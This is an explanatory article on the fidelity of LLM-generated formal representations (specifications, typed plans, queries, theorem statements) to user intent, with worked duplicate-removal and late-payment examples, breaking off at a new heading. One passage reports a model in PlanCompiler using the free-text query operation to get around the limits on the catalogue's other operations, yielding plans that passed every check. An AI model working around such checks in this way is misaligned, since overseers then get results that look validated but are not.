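# How faithfully formal representations capture what users mean in systems built on language models

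## What is a formal representation of user intent, and why use one?

A formal representation is a machine-readable object, with fixed rules of form and meaning, that stands between a person's request and the software that carries it out. Engineers also call it an intermediate representation. Examples include database queries, software tests, plans in a fixed format, and theorems written for a proof checker. People have written such objects by hand for decades. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them from an ordinary sentence, so someone who knows no query language can still get a query. Builders of these systems often use the word "compilation" to mean translating the sentence into a formal object and then into something a computer can run.

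Ordinary software can check that a formal representation is well formed and then execute it exactly, but it has no access to what the person meant. A query can therefore be valid, run without error, and answer a different question from the one the person had in mind.

### What a language model does when someone asks it to act

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. To act in the world, the model needs tools, which are functions that developers supply for tasks such as searching the web, issuing a refund, or editing a file. The model writes a call to one of these functions, then software executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model running in this loop is called an agent.

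Picking a token usually involves chance. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but the answers can still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, Horace He asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

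The answers differ because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. That order depends on how many other requests the server is processing. The small change in the sum shifts the model's probabilities, which can change its choice when two words are almost equally likely. He held the order constant, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the server took 42 seconds with this fix to do a job that had taken 26.

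With agents, small differences can grow because each action changes what follows. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service tasks and general assistant tasks, five times each. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, and newer models that solved many more tasks were only a little more reliable overall. Some models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. These results come from two benchmarks, one of them cut down to 26 tasks, so the size of the effect could well differ elsewhere.

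Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. This is a problem for auditors, because a transcript of one run is weak evidence of what the agent will do in another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore calls for running the same task repeatedly and measuring how complete the record of each run is.

### What changes when the model writes a representation first

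The alternative is to have the model produce one object and then stop. In *PlanCompiler* (2026), a single model call produces a plan in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Every step in the plan comes from a catalogue of operations with declared types. Software checks the plan, turns it into a Python program and runs it, without calling the model again. These are structural checks, which automatically test form, such as whether the types fit, whether every reference points to something that exists and whether the code compiles, but not whether the result matches what the user meant.

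Formal representations make results more repeatable, since a deterministic program gives the same result whenever it runs on the same data. They also make results easier to audit, which may matter more. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that when a model writes code instead of results, the code becomes the explanation, and an analyst can read, test and correct it before relying on it. *Compiled AI* (2026) applies this idea to healthcare paperwork such as prior authorization, where an insurer approves a treatment in advance and someone may later have to account for the decision.

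Only the writing of the plan still involves chance, and *PlanCompiler* acknowledges that another run may produce a different but equally valid plan. An organisation can store one plan and reuse it to get the same behaviour every time, but any misreading in that plan will also be repeated.

### Removing duplicates from a list

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows that even a simple request, such as removing duplicates from a list of integers, can easily be misread. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or to remove every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. Someone cleaning a mailing list wants one copy of each address, while someone who distrusts any invoice number that appears twice wants both entries removed.

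A model will typically answer with something like this:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The code puts the numbers into a dictionary, which holds each key only once and keeps the order of arrival, and then turns the keys back into a list. It runs and returns [1,2,3,4], which is wrong for the user who expected [1,3,4], and nothing in the code shows that there was a choice to make. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open choices that the formal version must settle. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what the program does. The gap is as old as programming, but he thinks AI widens it because models produce code faster than people can review it, and because the code looks right whether or not it is.

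A postcondition can settle the matter. This is a statement that must hold of a function's output once the function has finished. For the user who wants repeated numbers gone, Lahiri gives two conditions, which amount to the following:

```python
for n in result:
    assert numbers.count(n) == 1    # no repeated number gets through
for n in numbers:
    if numbers.count(n) == 1:
        assert n in result          # no unrepeated number gets lost
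```

The output [1,2,3,4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the input, while [1,3,4] passes. Both loops are necessary, because an empty list would satisfy the upper loop and only the lower loop rules it out.

Even this postcondition is looser than it looks. It accepts [4,3,1], since it contains no condition on order. It also accepts [1,1,3,4], because 1 occurs only once in the *input* and neither loop counts how often it occurs in the output. So a function for removing duplicates could return a duplicate and still pass. One stricter line closes both holes:

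```python
assert result == [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
```

But the function must now preserve the original order, which the user never mentioned. The user may or may not care about order, but writing the condition down at least makes somebody notice that there is a decision to make.

### The main kinds of representation

Similar ambiguities turn up in very different formal languages. The examples in this table are simplified, and most concern duplicates.

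| Kind | One-line example | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,3,4]` | Runs the function on this input and compares the output |
| Contract | `assert len(result) <= len(numbers)` | Checks the condition each time the function runs |
| Logical specification | `ensures forall n :: n in result <==> multiset(numbers)[n] == 1` | Tries to prove the condition for every possible input |
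| Typed plan | `{"op": "drop_repeats", "column": "email", "keep": "first"}` | Checks the step against a catalogue, then executes it |
| Database query | `SELECT DISTINCT email FROM customers` | Executes the query on the stored data |
| Policy rule | `deny claim if an earlier claim has the same invoice_number` | Applies the rule to each case |
| Theorem statement | `theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (h : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ 2 < n) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | Checks whether a proposed proof establishes it |

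The query in the table returns one copy of each address. To get only the addresses that occur once, the user needs `SELECT email FROM customers GROUP BY email HAVING COUNT(*) = 1`. A database runs both queries without error.

Policy rules often begin as prose that staff already follow. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a travel-pricing system in which a model helps turn written pricing policies into a decision tree. The tree must pass a suite of validators before anyone can use it, and a deterministic engine does all the arithmetic.

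Lahiri arranges program specifications along a spectrum from partial to complete, according to how much of a program's behaviour they define. Tests are at the partial end, since each one fixes the output for a single input. Code contracts, such as the postcondition above, come next. They apply to any input but only catch a fault when the program runs on an input that triggers it. Logical contracts, in languages such as Dafny and Verus, use expressions like "for all", and a program called a verifier checks them for every possible input before the code runs. Domain-specific languages, which are small languages made for one kind of job, are at the complete end. A description in one of these languages is detailed enough for software to generate the correct program from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system that translates the prose standards for network data formats into such a language. It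 has produced verified parsers, the programs that read incoming data, for 20 standard formats.

He does not recommend complete specifications for everybody. It takes little effort to write a few tests for the points where different models would interpret a request differently, and a team can specify more where a failure would do more harm. Combining levels of specification also helps, since a concrete test can expose a bad postcondition.

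Lahiri writes about code, so his spectrum doesn't include queries, plans or policy rules. They seem to belong near the complete end, because software executes them as written. A complete representation determines all of the program's behaviour, but that behaviour may not be what the user wanted. `SELECT DISTINCT`, for example, is complete but wrong for the person who wanted repeated addresses gone. The single test in the table catches the misreading that matters, even though it covers almost none of the function's behaviour.

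### Following the representation and following the intent

Any such system raises two questions: whether the execution follows the representation, and whether the representation follows the user's intent. Test runners, databases and proof checkers deal with the first, and proof checkers can settle it for all inputs at once. The second concerns fidelity, the degree to which a formal representation captures what the user meant. Lahiri holds that the user is the only authority on fidelity.

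*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a proof checker will reject a bad proof but cannot catch a mistake in the theorem statement or the definitions it relies on. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) finds the same problem in program verification, where traditional tools establish that code satisfies a specification but give little help in judging whether the specification captures the intended meaning.

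Mathematicians check whether a proof is valid separately from whether it proves the intended theorem. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its Claude agents had written in 11 days, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. Lean checked that the proof was valid. A separate program then confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, because a valid proof could have proved a different statement.

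According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities took the same care over the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November and certified both the statement and the proof. They could compare the statement with a formal version that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported well before any proof existed. Everyday requests rarely come with such a reference; for example, nobody has formally defined in advance what a particular customer means by "duplicates".

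### Why cheap proof makes fidelity more pressing

For most of the history of formal verification, proofs took so much work that few people had reason to worry about proving the wrong thing. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had verified by 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of code, while the proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. Language models reduce that work, and Kleppmann thinks proof-writing suits them unusually well because the checker rejects any false step a model invents and the model tries again. Once proofs are easy to produce, he argued, the challenge moves to the specification, and to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

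Formal verification has become easier. Besides the work on Fermat, Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions, as РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reported. Claude derived the specifications from the libraries' existing tests. This was easier because "does not crash" means much the same thing for every program and requires almost no knowledge of the user, unlike "removes the duplicates this customer had in mind."

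Kleppmann called the danger of losing subtleties in translation manageable, and writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. By contrast, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes specification review as unrewarded work that requires scarce expertise and that organisations will neglect unless they assign it to named people.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the disagreement. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from software projects. The model resolved 85% of them unaided and about 95% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than with none. In a separate trial, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. The auditors were also language models,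 so the 56% is a rough figure, but the lack of improvement was measured with ordinary tests that the model never saw. Kleppmann's "manageable" may still hold where an expert reads the specification, but it looks optimistic where a model writes the specification from a vague request and nobody reviews it.

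## When does a representation count as faithful?

Measuring fidelity to the user's intent requires a more precise definition of it. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which suit some kinds of representation better than others.

### Forbidding too much and permitting too much

A specification can forbid something the user wanted or permit something the user did not want. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour.

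A specification can easily permit too much. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a programmer who wants to factor a number C and specifies that the program must return A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the specification is changed to rule out 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a sorting specification that requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

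Smith also imagines a contract for a refrigerator that requires only an interior between 3 and 6 degrees. A supplier could meet it by delivering a cold plastic bag, while a working refrigerator would fail it if someone unplugged it or ran a toaster inside it.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user's intent as the set U of all programs the user would accept. If S is the set of programs that satisfy the specification, the specification is sound if U is inside S, complete if S is inside U, and perfect if S = U. Councilman and colleagues expect S to be larger than U even when the translation is good, because requests leave out details. For example, someone who asks for "a file at /some/path" has not mentioned its contents, its owner or who may read it.

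Whether an error does harm depends on how the software uses the representation. When a verifier checks code against a specification, an unsound specification blocks good programs and an incomplete one lets bad programs through. A database query, however, specifies almost everything about how to answer the request, so it excludes every alternative, including some the user would have liked equally well. This does no harm as long as the answer it returns is acceptable.

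### Matching an expert's version

The set U exists only in the user's head, so many benchmarks substitute an expert's formal version and count a candidate as faithful if it is equivalent to that version. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited one such benchmark, CLEVER, which has 161 programming problems. A model must write a specification from an English description and then prove it equivalent to a human-written reference.

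Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the benchmark's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 13 more entries, the English allowed a sensible reading that differed from the reference. On a first run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote defensible specifications for 147 entries but proved only 59 equivalent to the reference. Faulty references explained most of the gap. A second run, with more guidance in the prompt, left 105 entries unmatched. Sosso and colleagues then asked the model for every admissible reading of those entries, and 15 of the 290 specifications it produced matched.

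Equivalence can also be too lenient a test. A specification that contradicts itself permits nothing, so any two self-contradictory specifications are equivalent, even if their writers meant different things. An expert's version is useful evidence, but it is also a formal representation and may not be faithful itself.

### Truth conditions and the meaning of symbols

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal logic. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) defines a formula as representing a sentence if the formula holds exactly when the sentence is true. This definition doesn't require a reference formula.

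Faithfulness can be judged only once someone has fixed what the symbols mean. "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" might become Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B), where ∧ means "and". Changing the names to get P(a) ∧ Q(b) ∧ R(a, b) leaves the logic unchanged, but nobody could tell from the new formula that it is about cubes. Brunello and colleagues therefore judge a formula relative to a vocabulary, a plain-language meaning for each symbol, and any background assumptions. A database query for customers `WHERE active = true` may likewise be faithful if the `active` column records who has an open account, and unfaithful if it records who logged in this month.

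Even when the meanings are fixed, one sentence can have several correct formulas. "Every student passed some exam" can be formalized using a relation between students and exams, a single property "passed some exam", or grades, with each student getting a sufficient one. All three formulas can be true in the same circumstances, but only the one with grades allows later questions about grades. A formula that is faithful to the sentence may therefore not suit the task. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) let the standard of "same meaning" vary with the task. They also keep that standard separate from any computable test that approximates it, so that passing the test does not define fidelity.

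Other researchers divide the judgement into smaller ones. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) checks whether each symbol stands for something in the source, whether each formal statement matches its sentence, whether every claim in the source appears, and whether the conclusion follows. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares individual phrases and labels each match under explicitly stated assumptions. Smaller judgements make errors easier to locate, but they do not settle which assumptions to make when a sentence has more than one reading.

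### Allowing for several readings

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, build ambiguity into the definition. They start from a probability distribution over the formal versions of a statement that competent mathematicians would accept. A candidate F is ε-faithful (epsilon-faithful) if

Pr[F is provably equivalent to I] ≥ 1 − ε

where I is an interpretation drawn at random from that distribution. An ε of 0 means that F agrees with every accepted reading, and a larger ε means that it misses more of them.

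Their subject is mathematics, but the arithmetic is the same for a request to remove duplicates. Suppose competent readers divide as follows (the weights are invented):

| Reading | Weight | Result for [1,2,2,3,2] | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | 0.6 | [1,2,3] | 0.4 |
| Remove every number that repeats | 0.3 | [1,3] | 0.7 |
| Merge only neighbouring repeats | 0.1 | [1,2,3,2] | 0.9 |

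No formula can have a fidelity above 0.4, because no two of these readings are equivalent and a formula can match only one of them. Requiring an ε of 0.05 would therefore rule out every possible translation. In general, a formula's fidelity cannot exceed the total weight of the largest group of equivalent readings.

Hedging makes the score worse, because a specification that accepts all three results is equivalent to none of the readings. Its ε is therefore 1, the same as for an unrelated specification. That seems too harsh, since the specification reflects the ambiguity of the request quite accurately.

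A more serious problem is that competent readers may not read a request the way the user meant it. If this user wanted every repeated number gone, the formula with an ε of 0.7 is exactly right, and the formula with an ε of 0.4 is wrong for every list that contains a repeat. Councilman and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked language models for code to manage a remote computer. By "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", they meant that the remote computer should duplicate one of its own files, but all six models they tried wrote code that copied the file over from the controlling machine.

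The definition fits a published theorem well, because the consensus of mathematicians is arguably what the theorem means, but for a personal request the consensus is only a prediction of what the person means. No one knows the weights in either case, and Mohammad and Sheikh never construct the distribution.

### Why equivalence is too coarse for theorems

Provable equivalence is a reasonable standard for program specifications, because a user can swap two specifications that accept the same outputs for every input. A theorem statement has no open inputs and is either true or false. This makes equivalence far too easy to prove, since any two proven theorems are equivalent even if they mean different things.

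Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" holds whenever Q is true, even if P is unrelated. A prover can derive "there are infinitely many primes" from "2 + 2 = 4" by ignoring the sum and proving the fact about primes from scratch, and it can prove the other direction the same way. Any two provable statements are therefore equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that better provers make this test of equivalence worse, because they can prove more unrelated statements separately.

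An example from Mohammad and Sheikh's paper shows the flaw in their definition. The extreme value theorem implies that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set of real numbers reaches a maximum, meaning there is an x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. An unfaithful version swaps the order of the quantifiers, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivial, since x can be y. Both versions are provable, so the definition, read literally, gives the trivial one a perfect score. It rejects another unfaithful version, which omits "nonempty", but only because that version is false.

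An obvious fix is to restrict how equivalence may be proved. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes the intuition that two theorems are equivalent when each follows easily from the other, or at least is easier to prove from the other than from scratch. Logicians in reverse mathematics already prove equivalences from deliberately weak axioms. Their notion of equivalence is still too coarse for translation, because it groups theorems by the assumptions they need about which sets exist, and theorems from quite different fields can need the same assumptions.

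Researchers in autoformalization limit the proof techniques instead. BEq+, a test from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), assumes one statement and tries to derive the other with a fixed set of tactics (proof commands in Lean), so the result depends on which tactics are in the set. *ProofBridge* (2025) permits tactics that can equate theorems that differ only in their auxiliary variables, which an earlier test, BEq, cannot do.

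A short list of tactics does not fully close the loophole either, since some of them can prove an easy statement without using the assumed one. Li and colleagues built 100 non-equivalent pairs to test this weakness, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them. *AIProver* (2026) also checks whether either statement can be proved alone. If so, it rejects the match unless a direct proof used the other statement. This blocks many false matches, though it may also reject some correct rewordings of easy theorems.

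Li and colleagues restrict the steps a proof may use but allow any prover. A proof may rearrange the logic of a statement, rewrite part of it with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Lean's library, change variables, or weaken it, for example by dropping one of two claims joined by "and". A chain of these steps must lead from each statement to the other. A prover can therefore turn x + y = z into y + x = z, but it can't ignore one statement and prove the other independently. Because the permitted steps are fixed, a stronger prover can find more chains without loosening the standard.

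Li and colleagues still rely on some judgement about meaning. They assume that the library's equations connect expressions mathematicians regard as saying the same thing, and they concede that this is not always true. Their method also compares a candidate with a trusted formal reference, so a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference will pass. Whether such metrics define fidelity correctly is a separate question from how well they perform on real translations.

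### Can any procedure certify fidelity?

The difficulty predates language models. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that a requirement is informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. Smith argued that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, agree. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

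Smith worried mainly that a program and its specification rest on the same simplified model of the world. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would probably not have helped, because verification does not compare the model with the world.

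The argument applies to any automatic certificate of fidelity. Software can compare a representation only with something that has a formal description, and intent has none. If somebody wrote one, its own faithfulness would be in question, and so would that of any further description written to check it. Councilman and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their set U. Software cannot test whether a program belongs to U, and U may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle membership in every case. Only the user can judge whether a program belongs, and the users they have in mind cannot read the programming language.

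De Millo and colleagues' point about the informal step still holds, because it does not depend on how hard proofs are to produce. The verified seL4 kernel and the recent machine-written proofs have refuted their much broader prediction that nobody would ever verify a real system of any size.

They also noted that checking a program against a specification is useful only if the two come from independent sources. This condition matters more now that one model often writes both, since the same misreading can enter the specification and the code. This may partly explain why Claude gained nothing from writing its own specifications in the trial by Ma and colleagues.

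### What partial evidence can do

The argument rules out certainty, but evidence can still count for or against a specification. A single output of 1 and 14 showed that the factoring specification was wrong. Good outputs cannot prove a specification right, but they give some reason for confidence. Smith accepted this and noted that people usually trust programs because they have worked reliably in use. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) treats formal specifications as claims about intent that engineers should test against the documentation, the existing tests and the source code. Lahiri likewise proposes scoring specifications against tests.

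Mohammad and Sheikh quantify this kind of evidence. They generate "probes", related statements that should or should not follow from the original, and check whether the candidate gives the expected results. If each probe has a probability of at least α of exposing an error, then k independent probes will all miss it with probability at most (1 − α)^k. They estimate α at about 0.31 for the hardest kind of error, a change in the type of a mathematical object. Ten probes would then miss such an error about 2% of the time.

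The calculation assumes that the probes are independent and that the prover settles each one. It also assumes that the expected results are correct, but a language model produces them from the same sentence. If the model misreads the sentence, all ten probes may share the mistake, and adding more probes would not correct it.

Xu and colleagues study systems that revise a translation until it passes every check. Let w be the share of problems that end with a wrong translation that passes, and c the share that end with a correct one. Suppose a new check misses a fraction m of the wrong translations and rejects a fraction f of the correct ones. For a fixed sequence of candidate translations, the share of problems that end with a wrong translation that passes is then between m × w and w + c × f.

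If w is 20%, c is 70%, m is 30% and f is 10%, the new rate could be anywhere between 6% and 27%. An extra check can raise the rate because it sometimes rejects a correct translation, and the system then keeps trying until a wrong one passes.

These bounds are useful only if the error rates are known, and estimating those rates requires trustworthy judgements of at least a sample of translations. Statistical methods can reduce the number of human judgements needed, but they can't eliminate the need for them. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the translations and made the final judgement of their fidelity.

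### Do users know what they want before they see the options?

Users may not always have a definite intent for a specification to capture. Smith describes the factoring programmer as having wanted to exclude 1 and forgotten to say so, which is plausible, but the programmer may never have thought about negative numbers. In that case, the programmer would first decide whether to allow them on seeing −1 and −14, and the specification would not have missed any earlier intention. De Millo and colleagues remarked that the specifications of real systems change daily or even hourly, and that people revise them after watching a program fail. Some of those revisions probably correct a bad description of what people already wanted, while others record something they had not wanted before.

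A user who has not decided between two programs differs from one who would accept either. Councilman and colleagues consider a user who wants to download a code repository with a tool called git. A program might install git first in case it is missing. Many users would accept a program with or without this step, so their intent is definite and includes both. But installing software may require administrator rights, and a user who has never considered whether to grant them has no settled view for a specification to capture.

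In an organisation, it can also be unclear whose intent counts. Smith imagines a public that wants peace and a president who takes this to mean a strong defence. The request then passes through a series of officials and engineers, who finally ask a technician to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The technician's program may do exactly that and still not serve the public's wish for peace.

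A weaker definition sorts possible behaviours into those the user wants to allow, those the user rejects, and those the user has not decided about. A representation is faithful if it permits everything in the first group and nothing in the second. If the user has no view on order, a specification that requires [1,3,4] and one that requires [4,3,1] can both be faithful, even though they are not equivalent.

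The weakness of this definition is that a system can satisfy it while settling every undecided matter arbitrarily. The system therefore needs to show people which choices it has made. Councilman and colleagues built Astrogator, which can identify assumptions and extra actions in a program that go beyond the specification, such as a file's owner or an additional installation, so that the user can approve or refuse them. In their evaluation, however, they skipped user approval and accepted any program that satisfied the specification.

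## How is a request compiled into something that can be run and audited?

Suppose someone in a company's accounts department asks a system to "email customers whose November payment was late". The request is invented, and so is this payments file with four customers:

| Customer | Payment due | Customer paid | Money arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 10 November | 9 November | 12 November |
| Bea | 10 November | 20 November | 21 November |
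| Carl | 31 October | 5 November | 6 November |
| Dina | 10 November | not yet | not yet |

Bea was late on any reading, but whether the other three count depends on what the user means. Ali paid a day early, but the bank took three days to deliver the money. Carl made a late payment in November, but for a bill due in October. Dina has not paid at all, which the user may or may not count as a late payment.

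### From the sentence to the log

A model first turns the sentence into a plan. The plan below uses the format of *PlanCompiler*, which builds plans from a catalogue of typed operations. The real catalogue has no operation for sending email, so `EmailSender` is made up.

```json
{
  "nodes": ["CSVParser", "DataFilter", "ColumnSelector", "EmailSender"],
  "edges": [["CSVParser", "DataFilter"],
            ["DataFilter", "ColumnSelector"],
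            ["ColumnSelector", "EmailSender"]],
  "parameters": {
    "CSVParser": {"file_path": "payments.csv"},
    "DataFilter": {"condition":
      "'2026-11-01' <= due <= '2026-11-30' and arrived > due"},
    "ColumnSelector": {"columns": ["email"]},
    "EmailSender": {"template": "late_payment_reminder"}
  }
}
```

The nodes are the steps, and each edge passes the output of one step to the next. Nearly all of the model's interpretation is in the filter's condition, which defines a "November payment" as one due in November and counts it as late if the money arrives after the due date.

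Software then checks the plan's structure. The plan passes because all four operations exist, each produces the type of data the next one accepts, and no required parameter is missing. It would also pass with `paid > due` in place of `arrived > due`, or with the dates for November 2025, because the check does not cover what the condition means.

Next, a compiler turns the plan into ordinary Python:

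```python
november = "'2026-11-01' <= due <= '2026-11-30' and arrived > due"
payments = csv_parser(file_path="payments.csv")
late = data_filter(payments, condition=november)
addresses = column_selector(late, columns=["email"])
email_sender(addresses, template="late_payment_reminder")
```

The remaining steps don't use a model. The program emails Ali and Bea. It skips Carl because his bill was due in October. It also skips Dina, because her arrival date is empty and the filter treats any comparison with an empty date as false. Dina is the only customer who still owes money, but she gets no reminder, even though nobody chose to leave her out.

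Finally, the system writes a log:

```
14:02:07  plan 7f3a    "email customers whose November payment was late"
14:02:07  CSVParser    payments.csv, 4 rows read
14:02:07  DataFilter   2 rows kept
14:02:08  EmailSender  ali@example.com  accepted by mail server
14:02:08  EmailSender  bea@example.com  accepted by mail server
```

By this point the system has answered at least six questions that the request left open:

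| Question | Answer | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Due in November, or paid in November? | Due | The model |
| Late by which date? | The date the money arrived | The model |
| Are there days of grace? | No | The model, which left them out |
| Do unpaid bills count? | No | The filter's rule for empty dates |
| One email per customer, or per late payment? | Per payment | The lack of a step to remove duplicates |
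| What does the email say? | The standard reminder | The employee who wrote the template |

The user answered none of them.

### Moving the decisions elsewhere

Designers have some control over where such answers come from. *TopoIntent* (Qu, Ma et al., 2026) describes a system that turns a company's security requirements into a network layout, and its software fills gaps freely. It gives missing fields a default value and replaces any category the model uses that is not on the permitted list with the closest permitted one or "other". If the model puts a device in a network zone that does not exist, the software moves it to the first zone on the list. A model then adds zones and devices that the user never mentioned, to meet a security standard.

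These repairs keep the process running, but they can turn a mistake by the model into a different network without any error message. When the user has not named a security level, however, TopoIntent makes the choice visible by producing two layouts, each for a different level.

*Intent Engine* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It translates requests about computing services, and its parser extracts only the limits stated in the request and leaves placeholders for anything that needs context. In the payments example, the definition of "late" would stay blank until a subsequent stage supplied it.

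An organisation can also fix its definitions in advance. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), a plan can use only concepts from a model of the business that the organisation controls. If the accounts department had defined "late payment" there, the language model would have to use that definition. People who know the business would then decide what the term means, although the user might mean something else by it.

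### PlanCompiler: choosing from a catalogue

PlanCompiler's catalogue has 25 operations, such as reading a spreadsheet, filtering rows and querying a database. The model sees their names, descriptions and types, but never their code. Before anything runs, seven checks confirm that:

1. every operation is in the catalogue
2. every connection joins two steps of the plan
3. the types match
4. the steps do not form a loop
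5. no step is left unconnected
6. each step after the start has exactly one input
7. every required parameter is present.

The compiler then puts the steps in order and copies in prewritten code for each.

Required parameters can make hidden choices explicit. The sorting operation used to default to ascending order, so when a task asked for descending order and the plan omitted the direction, the output was ascending and still passed the tests. The developer made the direction a required parameter, so a plan must now state one, but the check does not confirm that it is correct.

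In PlanCompiler's evaluation, GPT-4o-mini wrote plans for 300 data-processing tasks, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote free-form Python for the same tasks. A task counted as solved only if all three attempts passed. PlanCompiler solved 278 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 202 and Claude solved 187. The plans cost $0.36 in total, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1's code and $18.39 for Claude's.

That is a good result for a small, cheap model, but the tasks suited the catalogue. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from naming a column of counts something like "total" or "frequency" when the test required "count", the name PlanCompiler's counting operation always uses. Counting those answers as correct would bring GPT-4.1 to about 246 tasks and cut PlanCompiler's lead from 76 to about 32. Claude solved 45 of the 50 tasks that moved data into and out of a database, while PlanCompiler solved 42.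 Stronger models have since replaced both baselines, so the gap may be smaller today.

PlanCompiler failed on 22 tasks. In nine, the checks rejected the plan, usually because the model had confused an open database connection with a database file. The other 13 plans passed every check and ran without error. In these, the model had counted inside a database query instead of using the counting operation, and the query produced a column called `COUNT(*)`. The query operation accepts any SQL text, so the model could use it to get around the limits on the other operations. The filter condition in the payments plan is free text of the same kind.

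### Compiled AI: generating the business rules once

*Compiled AI* starts from a structured specification instead of a sentence, so someone has to work out most of what a word like "late" means before the system begins. Software picks tested templates for routine work such as connecting to databases and retrying failed requests. The model writes only the business rules, in functions of 20 to 50 lines.

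The code must then pass four stages. Security tools scan it for known weaknesses, and other tools check its syntax and types. The system then runs it on test data in an isolated environment. Finally, the system checks accuracy by comparing the outputs with known correct answers. If the code fails a stage, the model receives the error message and tries again.

Of the four, only the accuracy stage tests fidelity, and it can catch only the errors that its examples expose. For the payments request, an example in which Bea should get an email and Ali should not would expose a filter that used the wrong date. But if every example customer had paid by a method that delivers money the same day, the wrong filter would pass along with the right one.

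One evaluation used 400 tasks in which the system had to choose the right function for a request and fill in its parameters. The compiled programs got 384 right, and the accuracy stage stopped the other 16 before deployment. Every program that passed ran correctly, but the accuracy stage relied on right answers supplied by the benchmark. A company automating a new process will have such answers for only some cases. The security stage missed five of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs.

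Compilation also saves money on repeated work. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens once, while asking Claude Opus 4.5 to handle each transaction directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions.

A worked example in the paper suggests how a rule can change when it is turned into code. A specification for approving a diabetes drug has a model extract facts from a patient's notes, and requires a body mass index between 10 and 100. The printed program doesn't test for this, and instead sends the case to a person if the patient's A1C, a measure of blood sugar, is outside the range 3 to 20. The body mass index test may be in the extraction function, whose code isn't shown. But none of the four stages compares the code with the specification line by line, and the accuracy stage would reveal the omission only if one of its examples had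 a body mass index below 10 or above 100.

### ARTIC: declaring what each step reads and writes

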